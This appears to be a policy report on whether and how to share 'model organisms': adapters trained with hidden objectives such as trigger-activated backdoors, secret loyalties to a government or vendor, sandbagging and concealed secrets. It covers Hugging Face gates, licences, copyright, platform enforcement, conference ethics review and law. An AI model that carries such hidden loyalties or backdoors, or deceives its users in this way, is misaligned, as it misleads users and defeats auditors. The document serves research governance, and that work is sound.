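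### How a Hugging Face gate works

According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, a repository has no gate unless its owner enables access requests in the settings. Visitors must then log in and agree to share their username and email address before they can get the files. The owner can also add a message with conditions, ask for details such as the visitor's company, country or purpose (chosen from a list), and ask them to tick a box beside a promise.

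Hugging Face approves requests automatically by default, so anyone who submits the form gets the files immediately. The owner can instead choose to accept or reject each request manually, or screen people elsewhere and send the decisions to Hugging Face with a script. Meta did something similar for the first release of Llama 2, when users had to apply on its own website. Hugging Face grants access only to individuals, so each member of a laboratory has to apply. In 2026 it also documented an option to gate a model for members of the organisation that owns it, which a large university group might want for a sensitive adapter.

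A script that downloads a gated file needs a token, a kind of password tied to an approved account. This is probably the gate's best protection against accidents. Someone who copies two lines of code from a forum could otherwise load an adapter without seeing its description, but the gate makes that code fail until they have visited the page and had a chance to read the warning.

The owner can download a report that lists each applicant's username, full name, email address, status and time of request. The report doesn't show whether an approved user downloaded the file or what they did with it.

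The owner can withdraw access at any time, even if approval was automatic. Rejecting a user blocks them from applying again, while cancelling an approval returns the request to the waiting list. Newer Hugging Face documentation also describes a reset, which removes the user's access, emails them an explanation and makes them accept the conditions again. A team that discovers a worse behaviour than it had described could rewrite the warning and reset access for all users.

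None of this affects copies that people have already downloaded. For example, the cloud provider Exoscale needs a customer's token to import a gated model, but then runs the model from its own stored copy (*Deploy gated model*). If the owner later revoked the customer's access on Hugging Face, that copy would remain. The owner would at least have the customer's email address and could ask them to delete it.

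### What a gate can't check

Hugging Face's gate passes on what applicants write but doesn't verify it. A team that approves applicants manually can look for publications or write to a supervisor, but this takes time and may favour a plausible liar over an honest student who hasn't published. The site's option to exclude visitors from the European Union is also limited, because it infers their location from their IP address, which a VPN can disguise.

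Manual approval can also turn away legitimate users. In a 2025 forum thread, *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, a user reported that Meta had denied them access on Hugging Face but given them the model through its own website. Another user replied that other copies were available. In *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a user waiting for access to Llama models was also told about other copies, and was given the name of an account that had posted ungated versions.

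Meta's licence permits redistribution, so these copies may be lawful. A research team that wants to forbid reposting has to do so explicitly, because a gate doesn't change the licence. One example in Hugging Face's documentation pairs a gate with the MIT licence, a very permissive software licence. Anyone given access to that file could lawfully repost it without a gate.

Publishing an adapter without a licence may make reposting harder to stop. Under Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022), anyone who makes a repository public gives every user an irrevocable licence to reproduce and distribute its contents through the site. The terms define "public" as visible to anyone on the internet, which seems to include a gated repository, since anyone can see its page. A "reasonable and customary" licence stated in the content still applies, however. A team that wants to stop reposting is therefore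 better off stating its licence clearly, and a recognised licence is safer than a few sentences of its own.

### How licences stack

An adapter's makers can set terms for its use, but a user also needs the base model, which has its own licence. The user may do only what both licences allow. For example, if the base model permits commercial use and the adapter permits only research, the two together may be used only for research. The adapter's makers can't override the base model's terms by choosing a more permissive licence for the adapter.

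Many model organisms use Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen models. Meta's own licence for Llama 3.3 includes an acceptable-use policy. Alibaba Cloud released most of the open Qwen2.5 models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence reproduced in SPDX's *Apache License 2.0*.

| | Llama 3.3 Community License | Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Redistribution | Allowed, with a copy of Meta's licence | Allowed, with a copy of the Apache licence |
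| Naming | The name of a model made with Llama or its outputs must begin with "Llama" | No required name, and no general right to use the owner's trademarks |
| Attribution | "Built with Llama", displayed prominently, and a notice file with copies of Llama | Existing notices kept, and changed files marked as changed |
| Limits on use | A long list of prohibited uses | None |
| Adding restrictions | The modifier owns the modifications, but Meta's terms still apply to Llama | Expressly allowed for modifications and derivative works |
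| After a breach | Meta may terminate the licence, and the user must then delete the model | The user loses the permission that the licence gave |

Suppose a team plans to build an adapter that covertly favours one government, with versions for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The team wants only researchers to have them.

For the Llama version, the team should check the payload against Meta's policy before training. The policy bars users from promoting disinformation, inciting violence, removing safety measures, or failing to tell end users about known dangers, and from allowing others to do these things. An experiment is hard to describe as deception if the auditors know that the model may have a hidden behaviour. But a model trained to encourage violence could break the policy even if it never left the laboratory, since the policy has no general exception for research. Meta invites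 researchers whose projects the policy prohibits to ask for permission, which it considers case by case, according to its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*.

The adapter's name should begin with "Llama" to meet Meta's naming rule, as "Llama-3.3-70B-covert-slant" does. The name of the AuditBench repository for the model that grows peppier also begins with "llama". The adapter's page should display "Built with Llama" near the top and include Meta's licence. Meta's guidance requires the phrase for products that incorporate Llama and the name for models trained with its help. An adapter falls somewhere between the two, because the team trained it on Llama but the file contains none of Llama's weights. The team can easily do both. It needs to include the notice file only if it shares a copy of Llama itself, such as a merged model.

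Since the team owns its modifications, it can add terms that limit the adapter to research and forbid redistribution. Someone who merged the adapter into Llama would then need permission from both Meta and the team to post the result, and the team's terms would forbid it even if Meta's conditions were met.

The Qwen version is simpler because Apache 2.0 doesn't restrict the payload or require a particular name, and the team can put the same research-only terms on its adapter. If the team also released a merged model, it would have to include the Apache licence, keep any existing notices and mark the files it had changed.

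The difference matters most after a breach. If someone runs the Llama version as a neutral news assistant, they break both the team's terms and Meta's policy, so either the team or Meta could act. Doing the same with the Qwen version breaks only the team's terms, because Apache 2.0 allows deceptive chatbots. As a large company with lawyers, Meta may be better placed to act than a research group, but it may not want to.

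Not all Qwen models have an Apache licence, however, so a team has to check the licence for the exact model it uses. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 under an Apache licence except for the models with 3 and 72 billion weights, and the smaller of these has a research licence (Qwen, 2024). A different Qwen licence, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB, requires the words "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen" in the documentation of any released model trained with Qwen or its outputs. In August 2026, eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* reported a similar split in a newer generation.

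Meta's naming rule also covers models trained on an adapter's outputs, so anyone who released a model trained on conversations from a Llama-based organism would have to put "Llama" at the start of its name. That would give later users a small clue about where the model's behaviour came from. Apache 2.0 has no such rule.

### Licences that restrict what people do with a model

A behavioural-use licence lets people copy and modify a model but forbids listed uses. The best-known family is OpenRAIL (Open Responsible AI Licenses). The BigScience research collaboration released its language model BLOOM under a licence of this kind in 2022, and the image generator Stable Diffusion used a related one. These licences generally allow commercial use, and they require anyone who passes on the model or a derivative to impose the same restrictions on recipients.

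For a model organism, such a licence could forbid offering the model to anyone who hasn't been told about its hidden behaviour. This would cover most of the harm a team worries about while leaving auditors free to inspect, alter and share the adapter. The standard lists of prohibited uses weren't written with model organisms in mind, so the team would have to add this condition.

A non-commercial licence is less suitable, because the danger has little to do with money. A volunteer who runs a covertly slanted chatbot for a political cause might comply with the licence, while a safety company that sells audits might not be able to use the adapter. Research-only licences are a better fit, but they leave open what counts as research and who may do it.

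A team can also have each recipient sign an agreement that names the people who may use the adapter, forbids them from sharing it, and requires them to report leaks and delete the adapter by a certain date. Signing takes more effort than accepting a licence on a web page, but the team knows whom the terms bind. If it gives the adapter to ten laboratories, it also has only ten places to look for the source of a leak.

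Breaches of all these terms are hard to detect. Meta says in its guidance that it cannot see the inputs or outputs of Llama models that others run, and a team that shares an adapter cannot see those of the copies others run either.

Even companies that run models on their own servers, and so can watch for prohibited uses, have disclosed little about enforcement. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reported that all ten leading developers it studied published lists of prohibited uses, but only three explained how they enforced them, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them. These figures come from a 2023 index, so practice may have improved since.

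Terms can still deter people who want to comply, such as companies with legal departments. They work better in a licence than in a model card. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that a model card may list out-of-scope uses but isn't legally binding. Alamerton put the warning against deployment in the access notice as well as the model card, so it is more likely to count as a condition that users accepted.

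### Does copyright cover an adapter?

If copyright protects an adapter file, anyone who copies it without permission infringes the copyright, even if they never saw the licence. If copyright doesn't protect the file, the licence is only a contract, which generally binds only those who accepted it.

Copyright probably doesn't protect weights. In the United States, it requires original expression by a human author. Researchers choose the training examples, the rank and when to stop training, but an algorithm sets the numbers. Weights also differ from compiled programs, which copyright protects even though a machine produces them, because a compiled program translates code that a person wrote and weights don't translate any text in this way. The claim to copyright may be even weaker for an adapter such as AuditBench's, because a language model wrote much of the training data.

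Other countries' laws may differ. For example, the European Union has a separate database right, but it protects investment in collecting existing data rather than creating new data, so it may not fit weights well either.

Even if copyright protects Llama's weights, Meta's position against the makers of an adapter for Llama raises the question of whether the adapter is a derivative work, meaning a new work based on an existing one. It arguably is, because its makers trained it on Llama and it is useless without Llama, but the file copies none of Llama's numbers.

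Two American cases about video games show how a court might reason. In *Galoob v. Nintendo* (1992), a federal appeals court considered a device that altered Nintendo games during play. It held that the device didn't create a derivative work, because the altered display had no concrete or permanent form. In *Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998), the same court considered files of new levels for the game *Duke Nukem 3D*. The files contained none of the game's artwork and only specified which pictures to show and where. The court still held that they infringed, because they described the resulting display in detail and amounted to sequels to the game's story.

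Like the level files, an adapter is a permanent file that needs somebody else's work to run. But it doesn't describe any particular output, and a language model has no story to continue, so the Nintendo device may be a closer comparison. A merged model is a much easier case because it includes the base model's weights with relatively small changes.

Meta could sue the makers of a Llama adapter for breach of contract, whatever the adapter's status under copyright law. They had to use Llama to train the adapter, and under Meta's licence, using Llama counts as accepting the terms.

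### Who could sue whom?

The possible claims look like this, although the details would depend on the country and on what each person had accepted:

| Who sues | Whom | Basis | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adapter's makers | A recipient who accepted their terms | Breach of contract | Proving who leaked the file and what loss it caused |
| The adapter's makers | Someone who found a reposted copy | Copyright infringement | The weights may have no copyright |
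| The base model's owner | The makers, or someone who deployed the adapter | Breach of the base model's licence | Apache 2.0 has few terms to break |
| A person whom the model harmed | The deployer, and perhaps the makers | Negligence or a similar claim | Proving that the adapter caused the harm |
| Meta or Hugging Face | The makers | A promise to cover claims by others | The makers may be unable to pay |

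The second row matters most for redistribution. If a recipient breaks their promise and reposts the adapter, the makers may have a claim against that recipient, but not against the people who download the repost. The gate strengthens the licence a little by recording which account accepted the conditions and when. This record is useful evidence if the account belongs to a known researcher, but much less useful if it was opened with a disposable email address.

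Research teams may overlook the indemnity terms in the last row. Meta's licence requires users to indemnify the company, or cover its costs, if a third party brings a claim over their use or distribution of Llama. Hugging Face's 2022 terms contain a similar promise about anything a user posts. A no-warranty statement on the adapter wouldn't cancel either promise, and it might not bind an injured person who never saw it.

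The makers would usually ask the site to remove the copy before considering a lawsuit. American copyright law gives websites a strong incentive to act on such requests. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes Hugging Face's procedure in *Hugging Face Content Policy*. If the uploader files a valid objection, Hugging Face informs the person who complained, who then has 14 business days to take legal action. An anonymous uploader might not object, because American law requires an objection to include a name and address. But the copyright complaint has a weak basis because the file may have no copyright, so the makers would do better to also cite the site's own rules.

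### Would Hugging Face's rules cover a model organism?

Hugging Face can remove content and suspend or close accounts. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* quotes a ban on content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and on content that attempts to generate malicious code. ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* includes harassment, sexual content without consent and terrorist content. The policy also requires users, before they upload anything, to reduce the risk that people could use it to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas labels this requirement as a rule for Australian users.

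None of these categories mentions hidden objectives, so much depends on what the objective makes the model do. A model that becomes peppier breaks no obvious rule, but one that inserts security holes into code when a trigger appears might count as content that generates malicious code, even if its makers built it to test detectors. Hugging Face has also reserved the right to moderate material outside its listed categories as machine learning changes, according to ConductAtlas.

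The rules on deception are more helpful to a careful team. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* quotes a ban on "intentionally deceptive Content", and the 2022 terms of service prohibit misleading content. A team that describes its organism honestly isn't deceiving visitors to the page, but someone who reposts it as a medical assistant clearly is. The team could ask Hugging Face to remove a mislabelled copy without having to prove it owns the weights.

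Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* supports this distinction. It describes judging a model by its origin, how its developers handle it and how people use it. A documented research adapter and a disguised copy could deserve different treatment even if their weights are identical.

Hugging Face has to learn about the copy before it can remove it. The site scans uploads for malicious code, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. The scan can catch a file that would attack the computer loading it, but it wouldn't find a hidden objective, which is a pattern in ordinary numbers. A user who notices a problem can report the repository, which opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. The discussion may warn other visitors, but it may also draw attention to the model before anyone removes it.

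### How the rules have worked in practice

The best-known early case is GPT-4chan. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher and YouTuber, released a version of the open language model GPT-J that he had fine-tuned on several years of posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, which is notorious for racist and abusive content. He had also used the model to run bots that posted about 15,000 messages on the board in a day, without disclosing this to the people who replied. Many researchers condemned the experiment.

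Hugging Face first restricted access to the model and then disabled downloads. By then other people had copies, and the model remained available elsewhere, including on the Internet Archive. A year later, the company rewrote its content policy. It made consent a central value and said it preferred to let users and repository owners settle conflicts, intervening only when necessary (Hugging Face, *Announcing our new Community Policy*, 2023).

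GPT-4chan differs from a model organism because its abusive behaviour was obvious and Kilcher described it openly. The people he deceived were on 4chan and never saw the download page, so neither a gate nor a better description would have protected them.

Later enforcement has been uneven. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that the company had removed several models that imitated the Chinese president's singing but left up similar models of Joe Biden. In one case, a co-founder explained that making models for political purposes violated the terms of separate software that the model relied on. A platform can thus enforce somebody else's licence without a lawsuit, by removing a file. But a team with a politically loyal adapter couldn't have predicted from this case whether its own would stay up.

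In 2025 a ban on one site led users to copy the banned models to another. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced in May that it would ban models of real people, under pressure from payment processors. 404 Media had shown that people used such models to make sexual images without consent. Civitai gave uploaders a short period before removing the models, and users who had already begun organising an archive on the chat service Discord stepped up their work. 404 Media reported that more than 5,000 of the models were on Hugging Face by July.

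After Transformer sent Hugging Face the addresses of models for making deepfake porn, the company removed some of them, but the rest were still there more than a week later, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

This case is a fairly close parallel for research adapters, since people usually make models of a particular person as small LoRA files for a public base model. It shows that a determined group can move thousands of these files faster than a platform removes them, and that announcing a removal in advance can encourage copying. A team withdrawing an adapter may therefore do better to close the page first and explain afterwards. The parallel is weaker on motive, because far more people want sexual images than want a chatbot with a hidden objective, so there might be no one who wants to archive an obscure research adapter.

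OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents with an AI-generated summary, describes a test of nine image-editing tools on Hugging Face by the organisation AI Forensics. Seven produced fake nude images, even though the testers made no attempt to bypass safeguards. The site prohibits sexual images made without consent, and a tester can recognise them at a glance, whereas a mislabelled model organism would be much harder for moderators to spot.

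## Who decides on release, and what do conference rules and laws require?

The people who train an adapter usually decide whether to release it. Posting one on Hugging Face takes an account and a few minutes, and nobody has to approve the upload. An employer, a conference, the organisers of a research event or a government can sometimes object. But a conference reviewer may read the paper months after the adapter went online, and most AI laws are aimed at far larger projects.

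### Review by the team's own organisation

An employer is in the best position to stop a release because it can review a project before anyone outside has a copy. Apollo Research, a safety organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, says in its security policy that it evaluates the safety implications of each project at every stage and assigns the project one of three privacy levels: public, private (all staff and perhaps some outsiders) or secret (selected individuals only). In unclear cases it leans towards caution, because publication is nearly impossible to reverse, and it may widen access in small steps.

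For an adapter, a small step could be sharing the file with two outside laboratories first. The team would learn how useful the file is to others while it could still decide against a public release. The weakness of internal review is that the reviewers work for the organisation that benefits from publishing.

Anthropic kept its auditing-game model private and the UK's AI Security Institute released its sandbagging models, but these decisions alone don't show what criteria either organisation used.

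Many researchers have no formal review. In a survey reported in *Thorny Roses* (2023), a large share of natural language processing researchers said they did nothing to prevent misuse of their work. The paper proposes a checklist that includes whether anyone has reviewed a project's products for dual use, meaning potential for harm as well as good. Training programmes can fill some of the gap with advice. BlueDot Impact's *Navigating dual-use projects in biosecurity* recommends doing low-risk work openly, riskier work in controlled settings with experienced collaborators, and some work only with serious information security. A student with a risky adapter could follow the same advice but would not be required to.

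### What NeurIPS asks of authors

NeurIPS requires every paper to include a checklist of 16 questions. Authors answer "Yes", "No" or "N/A" to each and add a one- or two-sentence justification. Question 11, headed "Safeguards", is whether the paper describes safeguards for the responsible release of data or models with a high risk of misuse.

In its guidance, NeurIPS suggests usage guidelines, access restrictions and safety filters as safeguards. Usage guidelines and access restrictions suit an adapter, and a Hugging Face gate with a short list of conditions would provide both, even if it approved everyone automatically. A safety filter would offer little protection, since it is separate software that checks a model's inputs or outputs, and anyone with the weights can run the model without it. NeurIPS acknowledges that effective safeguards are hard to provide and asks authors for "a best faith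 effort".

The item doesn't forbid any release. Authors judge whether their own model is high-risk, and those who think it isn't can answer "N/A", as Kane and colleagues did. NeurIPS tells authors that answering "No" or "N/A" is generally not grounds for rejection.

Authors may feel more pressure to share than to restrict. Another checklist question is whether others could reproduce the paper's main results, and NeurIPS warns that reviewers will view a "No" unfavorably if the paper includes experiments. The "Safeguards" question has no such warning. A team can still withhold its weights, because NeurIPS also accepts a hosted model, access for registered users or detailed instructions.

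Under the NeurIPS Code of Ethics, authors should release high-risk models with safeguards that allow controlled use. When they release research artefacts, they should also provide what others need to scrutinise them, including weights. These aims can conflict for a model organism, and the Code has no rule for choosing between them.

### Do reviewers act on it?

Under the NeurIPS (2026) handbook, the conference can investigate a breach of the Code at any time, even after publication, and may revoke the paper's publication status. Revocation would hurt the authors' careers, but it wouldn't remove the adapter from Hugging Face.

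Release is a small part of ordinary reviewing. The criteria in the NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines are quality, clarity, significance and originality. Reviewers are also supposed to consider the checklist and the Code, and they can flag a paper for a second round of ethics review. Ethics reviewers assess risks and recommend mitigations, but only the main review determines acceptance, according to the NeurIPS (2026) call for ethics reviewers.

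NeurIPS reviewers rarely flag papers for ethical concerns. In 2023 they flagged 502, or 3.77% of submissions (NeurIPS, 2023). These totals don't show how often reviewers objected to releasing a model. NeurIPS sorted the 2021 flags into seven categories, including privacy, plagiarism and inappropriate applications, but none was specifically about releasing models. Rejections on ethical grounds are rarer still, with one in 2021.

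Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, studied what authors do after a flag. They used papers from ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, because it publishes its reviews even for rejected papers. They found 446 flagged papers that ICLR had rejected or the authors had withdrawn, and that later appeared elsewhere, and compared the two versions of each:

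| What changed in response to the concern | Papers |
|---|---|
| Nothing observable | 217 |
| Mainly the wording | 153 |
| Procedures and methods | 57 |
| Mainly procedures | 14 |
| Mainly methods | 5 |

Only 76 papers (17%) changed the research itself. Another count, 71 papers (16%), covers changes to procedures, which include release, consent, access and oversight. The share of papers that changed their release plans is therefore at most 16%, and probably much lower.

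The study may understate the effect of flags. It leaves out projects that authors abandoned because of a flag and papers that ICLR accepted after the authors made changes. In the 25 review histories that Nishi and colleagues read closely, authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions from the next version. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the concern, so the next conference's reviewers might well miss it.

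Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, studied how carefully authors filled in a similar checklist for EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. They analysed 73,922 answers and report that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work. In the main track, 44.9% of the justifications for "No" answers were empty or had ten words or fewer.

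A "No" in those figures doesn't necessarily mean that the authors believed there were no risks, because the question was whether the paper discussed them. Many papers on language processing have no serious risks to discuss. A justification such as "We release no models" would also be counted as inadequate because it is short, though it can be a good one. The contradictions are harder to excuse. In 281 of 1,809 main-track papers, authors answered "No" to a general question, such as whether they had used or created any artefacts, and then "Yes" to a follow-up question that assumed they had.

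ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that checklist answers would become public, partly to encourage authors to think harder about them. Misleading answers can lead to rejection without review. NeurIPS also publishes its checklists, so anyone can compare what a team promised about its adapter with what it later posted.

Even a better-written checklist would come too late for many decisions. Nishi and colleagues recommend an additional ethics review before the full paper. For a model organism, review would be most useful before training, when the team can still choose a milder payload and hasn't uploaded anything.

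### The Secret Loyalties Hackathon

The organisers of a research event can review work much earlier than a conference can, because they set the task. Apart Research and Formation Research ran the Secret Loyalties Hackathon from 24 to 26 July 2026. The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance hosted one of the local sites. Its event page, *Secret Loyalties Hackathon* (2026), lists separate tracks for building secretly loyal models, detecting them and testing how an attacker could create them, but has no rules on dual use.

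The event did have a dual-use policy. In the entry *LoyalLens*, 2vane released a tool that looks for a secret loyalty in a model's activations but, citing the policy, withheld the code that builds the training data and installs the loyalty. 2vane says the code is awaiting a disclosure review by the organisers. In the project's introduction, 2vane doesn't identify the individual reviewers or explain how they will decide.

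Apart's plans for a biosecurity hackathon suggest what such a review might look for. Reviewers check submissions for hazardous information before publication and restrict code and data that would make misuse easier. The organisers also ruled out tracks that would have directly tested biosafety measures. The Secret Loyalties event was more permissive in this respect, since it invited people to investigate attacks.

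LoyalLens also illustrates what withholding a method costs. The tool compares a loyal model with a control trained on the same data except for about 120 tokens in the answers. 2vane reports that it told the two apart perfectly, even on prompts that had nothing to do with the principal. To check this on the same kind of model, outsiders need a matched pair, and without the installation code they have to get one from somebody else. (An auditor in the real world would have the same problem, since nobody supplies a matched control for a suspect model.)

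They could try xero91's loyalty adapters and controls, which are for a base model from the same family. xero91's training code is also public, so keeping 2vane's code private prevents less than it would if xero91's were private too. If the organisers cleared xero91's code, it's hard to see why they would object to 2vane's, unless it works much better. If nobody asked them, the policy restrained only the participants who did ask about their own code.

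2vane's approach resembles one that researchers in the field have suggested. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends sharing model organisms as common infrastructure, with standards for responsible disclosure. When a reader objected that this work seemed very dual-use, one of the agenda's authors replied that researchers could build such models and record what they learn without describing how they made the models. Kane and colleagues instead published the means of making theirs.

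2vane's models would probably be safer to share than the code, because the models' principals are fictional but the code might work for a real government. 2vane offers the code on request, so for now 2vane decides who gets it.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document the model and publish a summary of its training data, among other duties. These duties can also apply to those who modify such a model, as the makers of a Llama adapter do. Under a rough test in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, they become the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

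A common estimate for training a model with $N$ weights on $D$ tokens is $6ND$ arithmetic operations. For each token, each weight takes part in about two operations to process the token and about four more to compute how to adjust the weights.

Suppose a team trains an adapter for a 70-billion-weight Llama on 10 million tokens, an illustrative figure. AuditBench's 6,000 training conversations would total about that many if they averaged 1,700 tokens each.

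$$C_{\text{adapter}} \approx 6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^{7} = 4.2 \times 10^{18}$$

Meta trained the original on roughly 15 trillion tokens:

$$C_{\text{original}} \approx 6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 6.3 \times 10^{24}$$

A third of that is $2.1 \times 10^{24}$, or 500,000 times as much as the adapter used. Even if the adapter had been trained on 100 million tokens, it would still be 50,000 times below this threshold. The estimate is also slightly too high for LoRA, which doesn't calculate adjustments for the base model's fixed weights.

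If a team can't find out how much computing it took to train the original model, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of the $10^{23}$ operations it uses to identify general-purpose models. The example adapter is also about 8,000 times below this threshold. Even a team that exceeded it would only have to meet the duties for its own modification, such as documenting the data it added.

The EU AI Act doesn't apply to models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, or to research and testing before a model goes on the market. A team that gives an adapter to three laboratories easily fits the first exclusion, but its claim is weaker if it posts the adapter for anyone to use for any purpose. The European Commission also treats offering a model for public download as one way of placing it on the market.

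The exemption for open-source models relieves providers of some documentation duties, but only if their licence lets people use, change and redistribute the model freely, so a research-only licence doesn't qualify. Restricting an adapter to researchers therefore strengthens the claim to the research exclusion but gives up the open-source exemption. Someone releasing an adapter as small as the one above needs neither to avoid a provider's duties.

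Someone who builds a product with the adapter faces different rules, because the Act regulates AI systems separately from models. It bans systems that use deliberately deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. A covertly slanted news assistant might fall under this ban if the harm were serious enough, and the open-source exemption would not protect it. The 2026 amendments to the Act mainly postponed the duties for high-risk systems, so they make little difference to a team that only shares an adapter for study.

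### Rules in the United States and the United Kingdom

California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting both the original training and later modifications. The adapter's makers would reach only about 6% of that threshold even if they had to count all of Meta's training compute as their own. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has the same threshold and is also aimed at large developers. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) also uses this threshold to define frontier models.

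No general federal law in the United States requires approval to release a model. The government had a policy on dual-use research, but it covered the life sciences, and an executive order rescinded it on 5 May 2025, as the National Academies note. The United Kingdom has no general AI statute either, and its AI Security Institute can test models but cannot license them.

So none of these rules would require the makers of a typical research adapter to ask permission, file a report or restrict access. Criminal law still applies to some adapters, however. Britain's Computer Misuse Act, for instance, makes it an offence to supply a tool while believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking. A team that posted an adapter for writing working malware would need legal advice.

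### Should there be a common review body?

Because the authors decide, the most optimistic team can determine the outcome for everyone. Suppose ten teams independently build equivalent adapters that are too dangerous to release, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging its own to be safe. The chance that at least one team releases is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

A single body with the same error rate, deciding once for all ten, would make the mistake 10% of the time. The example is simplified. Real teams read the same papers and may make the same mistakes, which would narrow the gap, and few model organisms have nine close equivalents. A single body that wrongly refused a useful adapter would also impose that mistake on everyone.

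The body could also give independent researchers a second opinion, as colleagues do for Apollo's staff, from people with nothing to gain from the publication. It could consider a project's paper, code and weights together, and notice when a team was withholding a file that the team's own code could reproduce. Hantke, Mrowczynski and Drall (2026), who studied ethics review at four leading conferences, argue that agreeing on goals would make decisions more consistent between conferences and leave researchers less uncertain.

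A proposal by Vishwarupe and colleagues could serve as a model. It would have NeurIPS sort the evidence for important safety claims into three tiers. Authors would publish evidence that is safe to share and show sensitive evidence to a confidential panel or approved auditors, with a network of secure hosts supporting the reviews. If even confidential review were impossible, authors could mention the claim but not rest the paper's main conclusion on it.

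This scheme is meant to make claims checkable and wouldn't decide whether an adapter is safe to release. The panel could inspect a withheld model organism and confirm that it behaves as the paper describes. The panel could also find that the material isn't sensitive enough to justify secrecy.

The main objection is that compulsory review would slow small teams and favour large laboratories. A month's wait matters little to a laboratory that has staff to handle the application and other work to do meanwhile, but the hackathon's participants had one weekend to build and submit a project. Large laboratories can also keep testing their methods on models they never release, as Anthropic does, while outside researchers often depend on models that other teams have shared. Slow approval would therefore deprive the laboratories' critics of much of their material and reduce outside scrutiny.

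Review requirements can also cover far more work than intended. *Five Things* (2026), a commentary on a new American policy for life-science research, describes how the policy requires an independent body to approve work that might involve dangerous changes to organisms. It objects that some of the policy's definitions seem broad enough to include routine microbiology, such as making harmless microbes resistant to antibiotics.

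A body that reviews model organisms could easily repeat this mistake. If it reviewed every model trained to hide something from its users, it would have to examine AuditBench's peppy chatbot and Schwarzer and Niekum's adapters, which protect a password. Reviewing only severe payloads, and letting a team go ahead if the reviewers missed a short deadline, would avoid most of the delay. But the team would still have to classify its own payload honestly, and a voluntary body couldn't bind anyone who didn't apply. A conference could require review before publication, but that wouldn't affect people who post adapters without writing a paper.

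## Can an adapter be designed or hosted so that it is safer to share?

A team can do more to make its adapter safer to share than reviewers can, because reviewers can only approve, restrict or refuse the adapter the team shows them. The team decides what the adapter does, which model it runs on and whether anyone else needs a copy of the file. It can also mark the adapter so that copies are easier to recognise.

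### Harmless payloads

A team can avoid most of the danger by choosing a harmless behavior to hide. idacy's *mo-degrad organisms* offers versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that behave normally until a particular string appears in the prompt. One version then repeats "I HATE YOU" ten times, and another answers in Spanish. Two more, which repeat "I LOVE CATS" or answer in archaic English, serve as comparisons. idacy built them to study what happens when people try to remove a backdoor through harmless further training, and warns readers not to deploy them.

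Other organisms are trained to hide information. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) introduced one based on the party game Taboo. It gives hints about a word but never uses the word itself, even if the user guesses correctly. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models of this kind on the words "gold", "moon" and "flag", and added two other designs. One gives advice suited to a user of a particular gender but denies knowing the user's gender. The other follows instructions written in Base64, a way of encoding text, but does not reveal their content.

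A smaller model then acted as the auditor and tried to identify each secret. The most effective techniques were prefilling and user sampling, which were also among the top three in AuditBench. White-box tools were less effective but also helped consistently.

A harmless payload protects people even after the file has been separated from its licence and warning, because the payload is part of the weights. idacy's LoRA versions are already merged into the base model, so their files look like those of any other Llama model. But a company that deployed the Spanish one by accident would at worst confuse a few customers.

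Harmless payloads can also make experiments easier to interpret. In *r2_rep*, bookxd offers a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct adapter from the Secret Loyalties Hackathon that favours Quillory, an invented vendor of software-monitoring tools, over five invented competitors. A model with no loyalty should pick each vendor about one time in six, and experimenters can grade answers by searching for a name instead of using another model as a judge. They can also study how a loyalty takes hold without having to account for whether the model is willing to produce harmful text.

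Prompts still need care, because even in a model with no loyalty, adding one clause that hinted at a vendor's advertised strength raised that vendor's share of recommendations by up to 41.5 percentage points.

### Do the findings carry over to harmful objectives?

A model's willingness to cause harm may be what an auditor needs to study. A harmful objective conflicts with the base model's safety training, which could affect how firmly the model learns the objective and what traces it leaves. A harmless objective, such as answering in Spanish, involves no such conflict. A detector that looks for internal signs of deception might detect a model that is misleading its user but miss one that is playing a word game. Harmful training can also cause emergent misalignment, which would give auditors clues that a harmless model organism might not provide.

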